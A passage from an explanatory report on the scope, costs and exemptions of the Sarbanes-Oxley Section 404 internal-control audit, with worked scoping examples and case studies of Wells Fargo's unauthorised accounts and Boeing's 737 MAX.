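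The FDIC's rules for large banks also offered a middle course, in which management reported on compliance with designated laws but the accountant did not attest to it. The SEC consulted the banking regulators to reduce duplication, and said the most notable difference was that its own rules did not require a compliance statement. The text of Section 404 did not oblige the SEC to add one.

### What the audit cost

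The SEC's second reason was that many commenters expected substantial costs even from a definition limited to financial reporting. The SEC estimated that managers' work under Section 404(a) would cost about $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company.

The SEC assumed that a company would spend an average of 383 hours a year on the annual assessment over the first three years, and that the work would fall by 75% after the first year. That works out to 766 hours in the first year and about 192 in each of the next two. The SEC priced the time of a company's own staff at $200 an hour and that of outside professionals at $300. It had already revised its figures after eight commenters said an earlier estimate was much too low. One of them, Intel, said it was too low by a factor of at least 100. The SEC acknowledged that its data were limited, and it expected large companies to spend far more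 than the average.

The estimate left out the auditor's fee for the attestation, on the ground that the Act itself required the attestation and the PCAOB would set its standards. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports a 2013 survey in which auditors' fees made up almost half of all Section 404 costs at companies that needed the attestation.

Those fees rose steeply in the early years. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that companies that first became subject to Section 404(b) from 2004 to 2007 saw their total audit fees rise by more than 50% in the year they did so. Over the same period, fees rose by about 8% at companies already subject to it. Costs then declined, and in 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard with one that required fewer procedures.

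The latest official figures come from GAO. Auditors do not usually bill separately for the attestation, so GAO measured how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. In a sample of 98 companies, the median increase was $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. The median increase was $80,000 in the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditors to test controls in preparation, and $47,000 in the year after. In a separate analysis that controlled for revenue, companies subject to attestation paid 19% more than exempt ones. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

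Companies' own costs are harder to isolate, because the same staff and software serve other purposes. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, found that they averaged about $700,000 a year for companies with a single location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. These averages are not directly comparable with the SEC's $91,000, because they cover only companies that chose to answer, while the SEC's average covered companies of every size. But they suggest that the SEC's figure was a poor guide to what a larger company would spend.

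Some companies report much higher costs. The chief executive of Arcutis, which makes treatments for skin diseases, told a House hearing in 2025 that the company had spent $11 million on Section 404(b) and that the attestation had roughly doubled its auditor's fees, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. This is one company's argument for a wider exemption, from which it would benefit.

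The commenters were therefore right that the narrow audit would be expensive, but that did not mean the SEC had to exclude every other control. The SEC gave no estimate for a wider definition, and the cost would have depended on how much wider it was. Checking compliance with a few designated laws, as banks' accountants once did, is a much smaller task than judging how well a manufacturer runs its factories. Rejecting a wider audit because of its cost also requires some comparison with its benefits, and the SEC said that even the benefits of the rules it adopted were "not readily quantifiable".

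Cost did favour financial reporting in one respect. The SEC pointed out that the 1977 Act already required companies to maintain accounting controls, so part of the expense of the new rules was for work they should have been doing anyway. A compliance assessment would have had fewer existing controls to draw on, since the Act did not require controls over compliance.

### Exemptions by size

Since 2003, Congress and the SEC have dealt with cost mainly by reducing the number of companies that need an auditor's attestation. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest companies, and Congress exempted them in 2010. Emerging growth companies are also exempt, and must now have annual revenue below $1.235 billion to qualify. In 2020, the SEC exempted companies with a float of $75 million to $700 million and revenue below $100 million. This helped biotechnology firms, for example,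 which can spend years developing a product before they sell anything.

The case for these exemptions is that a fixed cost is a greater burden for a small company. It is less clear whether the exemptions hurt investors much. GAO cites an SEC analysis of 2014 to 2016 in which about 2.5% of the smallest filers made a material restatement each year, correcting an important error in published figures. The rate was 2.7% among the next group up, which needed the attestation, and 4% among emerging growth companies, which were exempt. Emerging growth companies also tend to be younger, so the lack of an attestation may not be the cause of their higher rate.

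The SEC's proposal of 19 May 2026 would go much further. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) explains that only "large accelerated filers" would need an attestation, and that the threshold for that status would rise from $700 million of public float to $2 billion. Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026) adds that a company would have to meet the threshold in two successive years and have filed reports for at least 60 consecutive months. Even a very large company could therefore go without an auditor's opinion on its controls for about its first five years as a public company. Managers of exempt companies would still have to make their own annual assessment, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026).

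The SEC estimates that its proposal would exempt 80.8% of the roughly 6,000 companies that file on domestic forms, but that these companies account for only 6.5% of the total public float (Hunton, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*).

Basing the exemption on float makes sense for an audit meant to protect investors, since the audit would still cover companies with 93.5% of the float. It would make much less sense if the audit covered accidents or breaches of the law, because the value of the wholesaler's shares has little to do with how many people its trucks could injure.

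### The auditor's traditional work

The SEC's last reason was that independent accountants had traditionally not been responsible for testing controls outside financial reporting, or for attesting to management's assessment of them. Taken literally, this describes past practice without explaining why that practice was good or why Congress's new law should preserve it.

Section 404(b) itself broke with custom. Before 2002, auditors gave opinions on controls over financial reporting mainly at large banks, which had to obtain them, and at companies that asked for them voluntarily. If custom were reason enough to leave a control out, it would also have counted against requiring these opinions from most public companies. The custom also had exceptions. Until 1996, accountants checked banks' compliance with designated laws. Elsewhere in the 2003 release, the SEC noted that, according to several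 commenters, auditors already performed attestations "on a broad variety of subjects".

The SEC's remark may rest on a better argument, that auditors lacked the skills to assess many operational and compliance controls. Accountants are trained to judge whether a company has recorded a transaction properly, and they had a professional standard for examining financial reporting controls, which the PCAOB adopted as an interim measure in April 2003. But few of them could judge whether a mechanic had serviced a forklift's brakes correctly. An auditor without the necessary skill might reassure investors with an opinion that told them very little.

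This argument is about who should do the work. If accountants cannot examine a forklift, a company can hire an engineer. But in Section 404, Congress reserved the attestation for the firm that audits the company's financial statements. The SEC therefore had little room to consider anyone else, and that firm's skills became a practical limit on what the audit could cover. Tradition thus matters more under Section 404 than it would for someone who is designing a new audit and can choose who performs it.

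### The difficulty of judging operations

COSO's framework suggests a stronger reason for leaving out operations, although the SEC did not give it. When an operations objective depends on outside events, as the airline's departure times do, controls can only keep managers and directors informed of progress toward it. An auditor could therefore report that the airline measured its delays promptly and accurately, but not that its controls gave reasonable assurance of punctual flights.

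In a 2002 comment, Simon Lorne of the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson raised a related difficulty. He wrote that designing and testing controls was "as much art as science" and that companies would always fail to anticipate some risks, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned against encouraging investors to expect a system of controls to eliminate a business's risks. Lorne was explaining how people should understand management's evaluation, not asking the SEC to exclude operations, but his warning applies most strongly to operations.

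Financial statements are easier to judge for two reasons. The first is that accounting rules come from outside the company. The wholesaler's managers can set their own target for delivery times and choose a slower one next year, but they have to follow the accounting rules on what counts as inventory. An auditor can therefore check the company's figures against those rules, and two auditors with the same evidence should usually reach similar conclusions.

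The other is that financial statements measure everything in money. If the wholesaler overstates its stock by $200,000 and the amounts its customers owe by $300,000, an auditor can add the errors and compare the total with the company's profit. The SEC relied on this kind of reasoning when it said that several lesser deficiencies could together amount to a material weakness. An auditor can't add a missed forklift service to a week of late deliveries in the same way. Auditors of financial reporting still need judgement, but they can weigh errors on a common scale.

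Financial statements also depend on events that a company cannot control, so the contrast is not absolute. The wholesaler, for example, does not know which of its customers will go bankrupt next year. Accounting rules require it to make a proper estimate from what it knows at the time, and an auditor can examine the records and judgements behind that estimate. If a body wrote equally detailed rules for some part of operations, that part could become easier to audit too, because how far an auditor can judge an objective depends partly on the standards already written for it.

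Outsiders can also check an opinion on financial reporting controls against later events. Cunningham (2025) told the same House hearing that effective controls do not guarantee accurate accounts, and that a company with weak controls may still report correctly. Restatements still offer a partial check, though they miss errors that nobody has found. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate their accounts. In 34% of cases the auditor had given an adverse opinion on the controls during the period of the error or the year before, and in 66% the opinion had been favourable. Even a partial check like this would often be impossible for an opinion on operations. If the airline's flights ran late after its auditor had called its controls effective, the cause might be poor controls or bad weather.

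All this applies to some operations objectives more than others. The wholesaler can ensure that every forklift is serviced after 500 hours of use, but it can only partly control whether a forklift ever hurts someone. An auditor could check the servicing by comparing the service records with the machines' hour meters, without promising that no one will be hurt.

Compliance fits the explanation badly, because obeying the law depends mainly on what a company does, and the law supplies a standard that managers did not write. But compliance lacks a common measure. A company is subject to many laws, and an auditor would struggle to weigh an expired driver's licence against a bribe, or to decide a legal question that the courts had not settled. These difficulties are serious for an opinion on compliance with every law, but much smaller for a short list of specific laws, such as the two groups that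 the FDIC had designated for banks. For such a list, the SEC's decision rests on the wording of Section 404 and on cost, and hardly at all on whether an auditor could do the work.

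## Deciding whether a particular control falls inside the audit

The SEC made reliable financial reporting the objective of the Section 404 audit, but auditors still have to decide which of a company's controls serve that objective. A fence or a gas meter can matter to the accounts at one company and not at another. Auditors therefore start with the financial statements and look for the controls that keep serious errors out of them, regardless of which department runs those controls or why managers introduced them.

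### Working down from the financial statements

The PCAOB calls this the "top-down approach" in AS 2201, its current standard. The auditor begins with the overall risks to the company's financial reporting and then looks at entity-level controls, which operate across the whole company and vary in precision. Having honest senior managers makes a misstatement less likely but will not catch a particular wrong figure, whereas a monthly head-office review of each branch's sales and stock might. If such a review is precise enough to deal with a risk by itself, the auditor does not have to test any other control over that risk.

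Next, the auditor identifies the significant accounts and disclosures, and the assertions in each that could be wrong. An assertion is a claim that a company makes by publishing a figure. If the building-supplies wholesaler reports $40 million of inventory, it asserts that:

- the stock exists;
- the figure leaves none out;
- the stock is worth that amount;
- the company owns it;
- the statements describe it properly.

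An assertion is "relevant" if there is a reasonable possibility that it contains an error large enough to make the financial statements materially wrong. At the wholesaler, the existence and value of the stock would almost certainly be relevant, while the existence of the office furniture probably would not.

Besides an account's size, the auditor considers how open it is to error or fraud, how complicated its accounting is, and whether the activities behind it could create large liabilities. At a company with several locations, the auditor judges significance from the consolidated statements, so an account that is large in one branch's books may not be significant.

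The auditor then asks what could go wrong in each significant account. The usual way to find out is a walkthrough, in which the auditor traces a transaction through the company's books. The 2004 standard, AS 2, required walkthroughs, and AS 2201 describes them as frequently the most effective method. An auditor who follows a delivery through the wholesaler's warehouse might notice that nobody records goods that arrive after the office closes. The stock and the debt to the supplier would then both be missing from the books.

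The auditor selects controls to test only after that. For each relevant assertion, the auditor needs evidence about the controls that together deal adequately with the risk of misstatement. The auditor doesn't need to test every control over an assertion, or to test two that do the same job, unless duplication is itself a control objective. The auditor can also ignore any control whose failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement.

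A control can therefore be part of ICFR without the auditor testing it. If the wholesaler's staff count the stock twice, both counts help keep the inventory figure right, but the auditor may test only one. The auditor's opinion is on ICFR as a whole, so AS 2201 does not require the auditor to gather enough evidence for a separate opinion on each control. The forklift servicing, by contrast, is not part of ICFR.

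### How materiality limits the work

Under AS 2201, the auditor applies the same concept of materiality in planning the audit of controls as in planning the audit of the financial statements. An error is material, broadly, if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Auditors usually express this as an amount of money, and the amount determines which accounts and risks they examine.

AS 2, in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), applies materiality at two levels. The auditor uses the level for the financial statements as a whole to judge how serious a deficiency is. When planning work on an individual account, the auditor also uses a lower level. This makes sense because several errors that are each too small to matter can be material together.

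Excluding every account smaller than the materiality figure would be a mistake. A company can usually overstate an account by no more than the amount it has recorded, but it can understate one by much more. If the wholesaler has recorded no liability for a lawsuit that will cost it $20 million, the omission makes the account look negligible.

Some small misstatements also matter because of who made them. AS 2201 treats fraud by senior management as an indicator of a material weakness "whether or not material". A finance director who falsifies $10,000 of expenses barely changes the accounts, but the auditor has good reason to doubt the other controls that depend on that person's honesty.

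### Controls with more than one objective

Many controls serve more than one of COSO's objectives. Paragraph 15 of AS 2 states that ICFR does not ordinarily include the operations and compliance objectives, but also that "not all controls relevant to financial reporting are accounting controls". A control that focuses mainly on operations or compliance is therefore part of ICFR if it also has a material effect on the reliability of financial reporting.

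Suppose the wholesaler's dispatcher keeps a log of deliveries to plan the trucks' routes. The log began as an operations control. If the accountants also use it to decide whether a sale belongs in December or January, an error in the log can put revenue in the wrong year. The controls over the accuracy of the delivery dates are then part of ICFR if the sales involved could be material, while the company's rules for choosing the shortest route remain outside it.

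Paragraph 15 of AS 2 is no longer in force. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), whose current version is AS 2201, superseded AS 2 for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. Its paragraphs on selecting controls do not repeat the rule, but they lead to the same result. The selection of a control depends on whether it addresses the risk of misstatement in a relevant assertion, "rather than on how the control is labeled". The labels meant here are terms such as "preventive" and "detective", not COSO's three objectives. The reasoning still applies to the dispatcher's log, because the auditor arrives at the log by asking how the revenue figure could be wrong.

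The rule thus remains a good description of how scoping works, although an auditor today would have to justify the choice under AS 2201.

### The fence and the stock count

In its 2003 release, the SEC repeated an example from COSO that shows how the same control can fall inside or outside the audit. A company keeps its inventory behind a fence, and a gatekeeper checks that anyone moving goods is authorized to do so. These are normally operations controls, because even if thieves get past them, a periodic physical count will reveal the loss and the company will record it in its accounts.

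Some companies rely for part of the year on perpetual inventory records, which keep a running total of goods received less goods sent out. A theft does not change that total. If a company prepares its quarterly accounts from these records without a physical count, it needs the fence and the gatekeeper, as well as its controls over the records, to keep the inventory figure right. The fence and the gatekeeper are then financial reporting controls too.

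Suppose thieves take $3 million of the wholesaler's $40 million of stock in August. If staff count the stock at the end of September, the company reports $37 million of stock and a $3 million loss. If it relies on the running total, it reports $40 million and overstates its profit. The fence is equally effective in both cases, but it matters to the audit only in the second, where no later check would correct the figure.

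This example is hard to reconcile with the definition of ICFR. The definition's safeguarding clause covers controls that prevent or promptly detect the unauthorised taking of assets, if the taking could materially affect the financial statements. A fence around $40 million of stock seems to be such a control, whether or not anyone counts the stock.

An appendix to AS 2, the SEC's *Safeguarding of Assets*, resolves the conflict through the definition of a material weakness. In its example, a company uses inventory tags, which help prevent losses, and counts its inventory in time for quarterly and annual reports. The count does not prevent theft, but if it works, it prevents a material misstatement, so a failure of the controls over the tags is not a material weakness. Failed safeguarding controls are a material weakness only when the company has no effective control of any kind to prevent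 or detect a material misstatement. The company must also record the loss correctly and disclose it adequately, so that readers can consider whether to act.

On this reading, a fence can fall under the safeguarding clause and still have no effect on the auditor's opinion. The auditor has little reason to test the fence when the count works, because a failure of the fence could not then make ICFR ineffective, but the fence may be essential when there is no count.

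The appendix lapsed with the rest of AS 2, but AS 2201 follows the same logic. The auditor must identify controls over the unauthorised taking of assets "that could result in a material misstatement of the financial statements". The SEC's definition refers instead to a material *effect* on the statements. If a company properly records a $10 million theft, the theft has a material effect because it reduces profit by $10 million, but it causes no misstatement.

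This solution leaves the safeguarding clause with little effect. COSO had defined safeguarding controls in 1994 partly because it accepted that some readers of a management report would expect the report to cover them. Under the appendix, a company could lose a material amount of inventory every year and still have effective ICFR, as long as it counted and reported the losses. The PCAOB's reading fits the rest of the audit, which focuses entirely on misstatement, and shareholders do learn about the losses. But anyone who takes "safeguarding" in its ordinary sense would expect more from the auditor.

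The appendix also puts business continuity planning outside ICFR. The wholesaler may have a plan for moving to another warehouse after a flood. That plan could affect whether the wholesaler can produce accounts in some future year, but it doesn't affect how the wholesaler records transactions now.

### Two signatures on a cheque

The rule that two people must sign every large cheque is more likely than a fence to count as part of ICFR, because the definition also expressly covers controls that keep spending within what managers and directors have authorised. But the auditor may still be able to rely on a different control, such as AS 2's example of a monthly reconciliation that reveals an unauthorised transaction after an authorisation procedure has failed.

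Suppose a manager at the wholesaler gets round the rule and writes himself a cheque for $6 million. If he makes no entry in the books, the bank statement will show $6 million less than the company's records, and the reconciliation will expose the difference. If he enters the payment as consultants' fees, the two records will agree, and the accounts will present a theft as an ordinary expense. In that case the second signature matters, unless another control, such as matching each payment to a contract, would uncover the fraud.

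A detective control such as a reconciliation can make up for a failed preventive control only if it would catch the same misstatement. AS 2201 requires any compensating control to be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material.

### Laws that affect the accounts directly

Some controls over legal compliance are also part of ICFR. When the SEC explained its definition, it cited an auditing standard that required auditors to consider a company's compliance with laws that have a "direct and material effect" on the financial statements. The AICPA's usual example is income tax law.

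Tax law directly affects the accounts because it determines the tax charge. A company that misreads the law will report the wrong charge, even if the tax authority never notices. Rules on which costs a government contractor may bill can determine its revenue in the same way.

Most laws affect the accounts only indirectly. If the wholesaler lets an unlicensed driver take out a truck, no figure in the accounts changes that day. If the driver crashes, the company may have to pay damages or a fine, which its accountants need to know about. Checking drivers' licences makes such a liability less likely but doesn't help ensure that the company records it. Requiring managers to report every accident to the legal and finance staff does help ensure that. The audit therefore covers the accident reporting, if the liabilities could be material, but not the licence check.

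This distinction is harder to apply to a whole compliance department, which usually tries to prevent breaches and also reports the ones it finds. The PCAOB faced this problem when it wrote AS 2.

### The dispute over ineffective compliance departments

The PCAOB's October 2003 proposal listed circumstances that auditors should regard as strong indicators of a material weakness. Auditors had historically reported few material weaknesses, and the Board worried that they had sometimes found one without reporting it as such. One item on the list was "an ineffective regulatory compliance function" at a complex company in a highly regulated industry, such as banking or pharmaceuticals.

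The label meant that any circumstance on the list would count as at least a significant deficiency, a category below material weakness that the auditor had to report to the company's audit committee. The Board also wanted auditors to lean towards treating these circumstances as material weaknesses, and a single material weakness would make the company's ICFR ineffective.

In an appendix to *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the PCAOB reports that several commenters, particularly companies in highly regulated industries, objected to this item. They agreed that a poor compliance department was an internal control problem, but argued that it concerned operations and compliance, not financial reporting. Many wanted the item deleted. A smaller number suggested limiting it to failures where the related breaches of law could have a direct and material effect on the financial statements.

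These companies had an interest in the outcome because the item would have applied to them. But they were right about the definition, and the Board conceded that its proposal would cover matters outside ICFR. Without a limit, an auditor might have reported a material weakness because a drug maker's compliance staff mishandled patients' complaints, even if this created no risk of error in the company's accounts.

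The Board kept the item but narrowed it, so that in the final standard it "relates solely" to aspects of the compliance function where breaches of law could have a material effect on the reliability of financial reporting. The Board did not adopt the commenters' word "direct", so the final wording could cover more than tax and similar laws. If a bank's compliance staff failed to notice that its branches had overcharged customers by $200 million, the bank might owe refunds that were missing from its accounts. The accounts would then be unreliable, even though the consumer law involved does not set a figure in them as tax law does.

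The word "reliability" limits the item in another way. A large fine has a material effect on a company's financial statements even when the company records it correctly, but it makes the reporting unreliable only if the accountants might miss it or estimate it badly.

The item has since disappeared. The list in AS 2201 has only four indicators:

- fraud by senior management;
- a restatement to correct a material misstatement;
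- a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's own controls would have missed;
- ineffective oversight of financial reporting by the audit committee.

AS 2 listed eight indicators of a material weakness. The current list, in AS 2201, omits four of them: an ineffective compliance function, ineffective internal audit or risk assessment, significant deficiencies left uncorrected for too long, and an ineffective control environment. AS 2201 still requires auditors to evaluate the control environment, so the PCAOB plainly thinks it matters. An item's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the Board considers the subject irrelevant.

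An auditor today has to judge a weak compliance department by the general definition of a material weakness. It can still meet that definition, although it is no longer on the list.

### Six controls at a manufacturer

An invented company casts brass valves at four foundries and earns $100 million a year before tax. Its auditor sets materiality at $5 million, or 5% of pre-tax profit, a common starting point. The company holds $80 million of inventory, most of it metal, and its annual tax charge is $25 million. The auditor must decide whether each of six company controls falls inside the audit.

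| Control | Inside the audit? | Misstatement that could follow if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stock security | Only if the company reports without a physical count | $8 million of stolen metal still in the books |
| Worker safety | No | None, provided that the company accounts properly for injury claims |
| Emissions permits | Limiting emissions: no. Reporting breaches: yes | An unrecorded fine of up to $12 million |
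| Accrual of fines | Yes | The same $12 million |
| Tax | Yes | $5 million if the charge is wrong by 20% |
| Production yields | Saving metal: no. Recording losses: yes | $6.3 million of metal that no longer exists |

**Stock security.** The foundries have fences, guards and a scale that weighs every truck on the way out. If staff count and weigh the metal at the end of each quarter, the auditor can test that count instead of the fences and the scale. If they count only in December and thieves take $8 million of metal in May, the June accounts will still include that metal, and the company will overstate its quarterly profit of about $25 million by almost a third. The audit assesses controls as of year-end, but the PCAOB explained in 2004 that these include controls over quarterly reports. The audit therefore covers the fences and the scale if staff count only in December.

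The guards on the foundry's presses and the rules on protective clothing fall outside the audit, even though a serious accident might cost the company $30 million in damages, six times the materiality figure. Materiality in this audit measures errors in the accounts, and a press guard doesn't affect whether the accountants record a claim. The procedure by which foundry managers tell the finance staff about injuries does affect this, so it falls inside the audit, along with the company's other controls over liabilities.

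**Emissions permits.** Each foundry has a permit that limits what its furnaces may release. Engineers maintain filters to stay within the limit and take readings to check that they have. The filters are outside the audit for the same reason as the guards on the presses. If the regulator can fine the company up to $12 million for a breach, the accountants need to know when a reading has exceeded the limit, so the controls that ensure engineers report every such reading are inside the audit. If the company also had to buy an allowance for each tonne it released, the meter readings would directly determine a cost. Controls over the meters' accuracy would then also be inside, if the sums were large enough.

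The main risk in the company's accrual for fines is that it is incomplete. The company has recorded only $1 million, well below materiality, but the figure could be too low by $12 million, so an auditor who looked only at the balance would wrongly leave the account out. Accounting rules require a company to record a fine once it is probable and can be reasonably estimated, and may require disclosure of a fine that is only reasonably possible. The relevant control might be a quarterly meeting at which engineers, lawyers and accountants review every known breach. This control is inside the audit because it determines which fines the company records or discloses.

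A one-fifth error in the $25 million tax charge would reach the materiality figure, so controls over how staff apply tax law to the foundries' income and spending fall inside the audit, even though their purpose is compliance. Some of the tax department's other controls fall outside it. For example, a reminder to renew a $500 local business licence could fail every year without affecting the auditor's opinion.

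**Production yields.** Some metal is always lost in melting. The engineers' efforts to reduce the loss are an operations matter, and the AICPA lists controls against the excess use of materials among those a financial statement auditor can generally ignore. But the accountants also use the recorded loss to work out how much metal is still in production, where it is hard to count. Suppose the foundries put $90 million of metal into their furnaces in a quarter and record a loss of 3% when the true figure is 10%. The books will then include $6.3 million of metal that was lost (7% of $90 million). The controls over recording the loss are therefore inside the audit. The foundries could waste 10% of their metal every quarter without a material weakness, as long as they recorded the waste correctly.

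As well as sorting the controls one at a time, the auditor must consider whether deficiencies amount to a material weakness in combination, under AS 2201. Suppose the company improves its records of metal losses so that the largest likely error is $3 million, while a weakness in the count at one foundry could hide another $3 million. Neither amount is material alone, but both would overstate inventory, by $6 million in total.

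The boundary also moves with the company's profits. If profit fell to $40 million and the auditor kept to 5%, materiality would fall to $2 million. The auditor might then have to examine accounts that were too small to matter the year before, although nothing in the foundries had changed.

### Testing too much or too little

An auditor who works through a list of everything the company calls a control will test too much. At the valve manufacturer, this might mean inspecting the guards on the presses, or testing the fences as well as a reliable quarterly count. One sign of this mistake is a test with no account or assertion beside it in the auditor's plan. AS 2 required auditors to "clearly link" each control with the accounts and assertions it related to, and a control with no such link is a good candidate for removal. Another sign is a long list of deficiencies that nobody can express as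 a possible error in the accounts.

The PCAOB reports that many companies considered the audit proposed in AS 2 excessive, and that some wanted the auditor to use a "risk analysis" to select a few controls. The Board kept its approach in 2004, reasoning that Congress had required the auditor to test controls directly. In 2007 the Board's new standard made risk the basis for choosing controls. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) accompanied new guidance for managers, meant to make their evaluations more efficient and more effective.

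Auditors who test too little often start by judging a control by its label. They may leave out the metal-loss records because engineers keep them, or the accrual for fines because its balance is small. They may also rely on a head-office review that is too general to catch the error. During the audit, the mistake may show up as a relevant assertion that no control adequately covers. Afterwards, it may show up as a restatement, a large write-down when staff finally count the stock, or a fine for which the company had recorded nothing.

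A surprise of this kind does not prove that the scope was wrong. The company's controls may have been sound if nobody could reasonably have known about the breach that led to a fine. But if the foundry's engineers knew about it for six months and the accountants did not, the control for reporting such breaches to the accountants was missing or had failed.

Managers might also try to keep the auditor away from the metal-loss records by calling them operational. Under AS 2201, if managers restrict the scope of the audit in this way, the auditor must either decline to give an opinion or withdraw. Leaving out the guards on the presses is not such a restriction, because the opinion does not cover them.

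Too much testing shows up immediately in the auditor's hours and fees, but too little can go unnoticed for years because a company with a missing control may keep producing correct accounts. AS 2 warned auditors that finding no misstatement in an account is not evidence that the controls over it work.

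## What a clean Section 404 opinion leaves unexamined

An auditor can scope a Section 404 audit correctly and give a clean opinion to a company whose staff are breaking the law or whose products are unsafe. This happened at Wells Fargo, where employees opened bank accounts that customers had not asked for, and at Boeing, whose 737 MAX airliner crashed twice in less than five months. In a case against the software company SolarWinds, a federal judge declined to extend the 1977 accounting law to computer security.

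### The unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, set its branch staff high targets for selling products such as checking accounts and credit cards. Some employees met these targets by opening accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016 the bank settled with several authorities, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The next month, four U.S. senators wrote to the bank's auditor, KPMG. The senators counted more than a million unauthorised deposit accounts and over 560,000 fraudulent credit card applications, and noted that the bank had dismissed 5,300 employees over five years.

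KPMG had given Wells Fargo a clean opinion on ICFR for every year from 2011 to 2015. In the last of these, included in the bank's *2015 Annual Report*, KPMG concluded that the bank had "maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control over financial reporting" at the end of 2015, judged by COSO's 2013 criteria. The opinion repeats the SEC's definition of ICFR and warns that such controls may not prevent or detect misstatements. It does not state that controls over operations and legal compliance are excluded, so readers have to work that out from the definition.

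The senators asked whether KPMG had known about the illegal practices, whether it had assessed the controls meant to prevent them, whether anyone at the bank had misled it, and whether it still stood by its opinions. They thought the clean opinions raised doubts about KPMG's work and about how the PCAOB was implementing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

KPMG's chief executive, Doughtie (2016), replied that employees can break the law without much effect on a company's accounts or its ICFR. She said that KPMG had known of improper sales practices. Its auditors had interviewed the bank's investigators and lawyers and read the reports sent to the audit committee. They knew that the bank had begun investigating staff in Southern California in 2013, and from 2015 they followed a lawsuit by the Los Angeles city attorney. Doughtie said that the bank's executives knew everything that KPMG knew.

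Doughtie then explained why the practices had not affected the opinion. If an employee moves a customer's money from one account into several, the bank still owes the customer the same amount, and she wrote that the financial statements report only total deposits. This is nearly right, but the 2015 balance sheet divides the $1,223 billion of deposits into interest-bearing and non-interest-bearing deposits, so moving money into an unauthorised savings account could shift it from one line to the other. The smaller line alone was $352 billion, so a material error would have required an enormous number of such transfers.

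The unauthorised accounts also produced fees, which the bank had recorded as income. An outside consultant put these fees at less than $5 million over five years, and the CFPB put them at less than $2.5 million. The bank's profit before tax in 2015 was $33.6 billion. If an auditor set materiality at 5% of that profit, as in the example of the valve manufacturer, the threshold would be about $1.7 billion, more than 300 times the consultant's five-year figure.

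Doughtie added that KPMG had considered who was involved as well as the amounts, and that none of those people worked in financial reporting or could influence it. KPMG therefore stood by all five opinions, though it said it would follow an investigation that the bank's independent directors had begun.

### The senators' second letter

The directors published their findings in April 2017, and later that month the U.S. senators took their complaint to the PCAOB. The senators found it hard to understand how the scandal could have had no effect on financial reporting controls. The bank's shares had fallen 12% in the month after the news broke. In the last quarter of 2016, new credit card applications were 43% lower than a year earlier, and customers opened 40% fewer checking accounts. A consultant had predicted that the bank could lose $4 billion in revenue.

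These figures show how much the scandal mattered to shareholders, but not that the earlier accounts were wrong. The 2015 accounts measure what the bank earned that year and what it owned and owed at year-end. If customers leave in late 2016, the loss belongs in the accounts for 2016 and later. The bank's legal liabilities are a better place to look for a misstatement, because a bank must record a payment once it is probable and can be estimated. But the CFPB's fine was $100 million, well below any likely materiality threshold. To argue that the bank should have recorded more in 2015, a critic would need evidence that larger payments were already probable.

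The senators had a stronger argument in the directors' report. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the root cause was the Community Bank's sales culture and the pressure it put on employees, and Wells Fargo's decentralised structure gave too much autonomy to the division's leaders, who resisted outside scrutiny. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and her chief risk officer kept the board from learning how many employees had been dismissed for sales violations. The senators pointed out that KPMG had called ICFR effective in this same structure.

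This argument is within the audit's scope, because the PCAOB's AS 2201 requires the auditor to evaluate the control environment, including the integrity of top management. An executive who hides the number of dismissals from the board might also hide a bad loan. However, the standard limits this evaluation to whether management's style and values support effective financial reporting, and the directors did not report that anyone had falsified the accounts.

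Doughtie's letter only partly answers the argument. The CFPB had blamed employees trying to earn credit under the incentive scheme, and it was natural to say that they had no influence over the accounts. The directors later blamed more senior people. In February 2017 the board dismissed four executives of the Community Bank, including its head of strategic planning and finance, who oversaw the sales goals. His title does not prove that he influenced the bank's published figures, but it makes KPMG's claim about who was involved less secure than its claim about the amounts.

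The senators also told the PCAOB that KPMG had considered only the size of the sums, which was unfair because Doughtie had expressly said otherwise. Finally, they asked whether auditors who learn of illegal conduct at a client have any duty to report it publicly. The definition of ICFR does not imply such a duty. The PCAOB later proposed to widen auditors' responsibilities for illegal acts.

### A published figure that the audit did not cover

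The unauthorised accounts did distort one figure that investors used. Wells Fargo regularly published a measure of "cross-selling", its success in selling more products to existing customers, and presented it as central to its strategy. In February 2020 the SEC charged the bank with misleading investors about that strategy between 2012 and 2016. The bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the SEC's and the Justice Department's cases, including $500 million to the SEC.

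According to the SEC, the cross-selling figure included many unused or unauthorised accounts, and the bank had failed to tell investors that its sales model was causing widespread misconduct. The SEC found that the bank had committed securities fraud.

The bank's cross-selling figure was not an item in the financial statements, so KPMG did not have to test the controls over it. The figure fell under disclosure controls, a wider category that management evaluates and no auditor has to examine. Investors who relied on the figure had only management's word, given in the 2015 annual report on the page before KPMG's opinion, that the disclosure controls were effective too.

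The Wells Fargo audit therefore did not cover whether branch staff obeyed the law, which is a compliance objective. It also did not cover a misleading number that the bank had published, which falls under reporting objectives in COSO's 2013 sense. An audit of all the bank's important published figures might have led an auditor to ask how many of the accounts were real, even without giving an opinion on the bank's conduct.

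### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's failure was in engineering and safety. Two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people in total. In both, flight-control software that relied on only one sensor at a time received faulty readings and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX.

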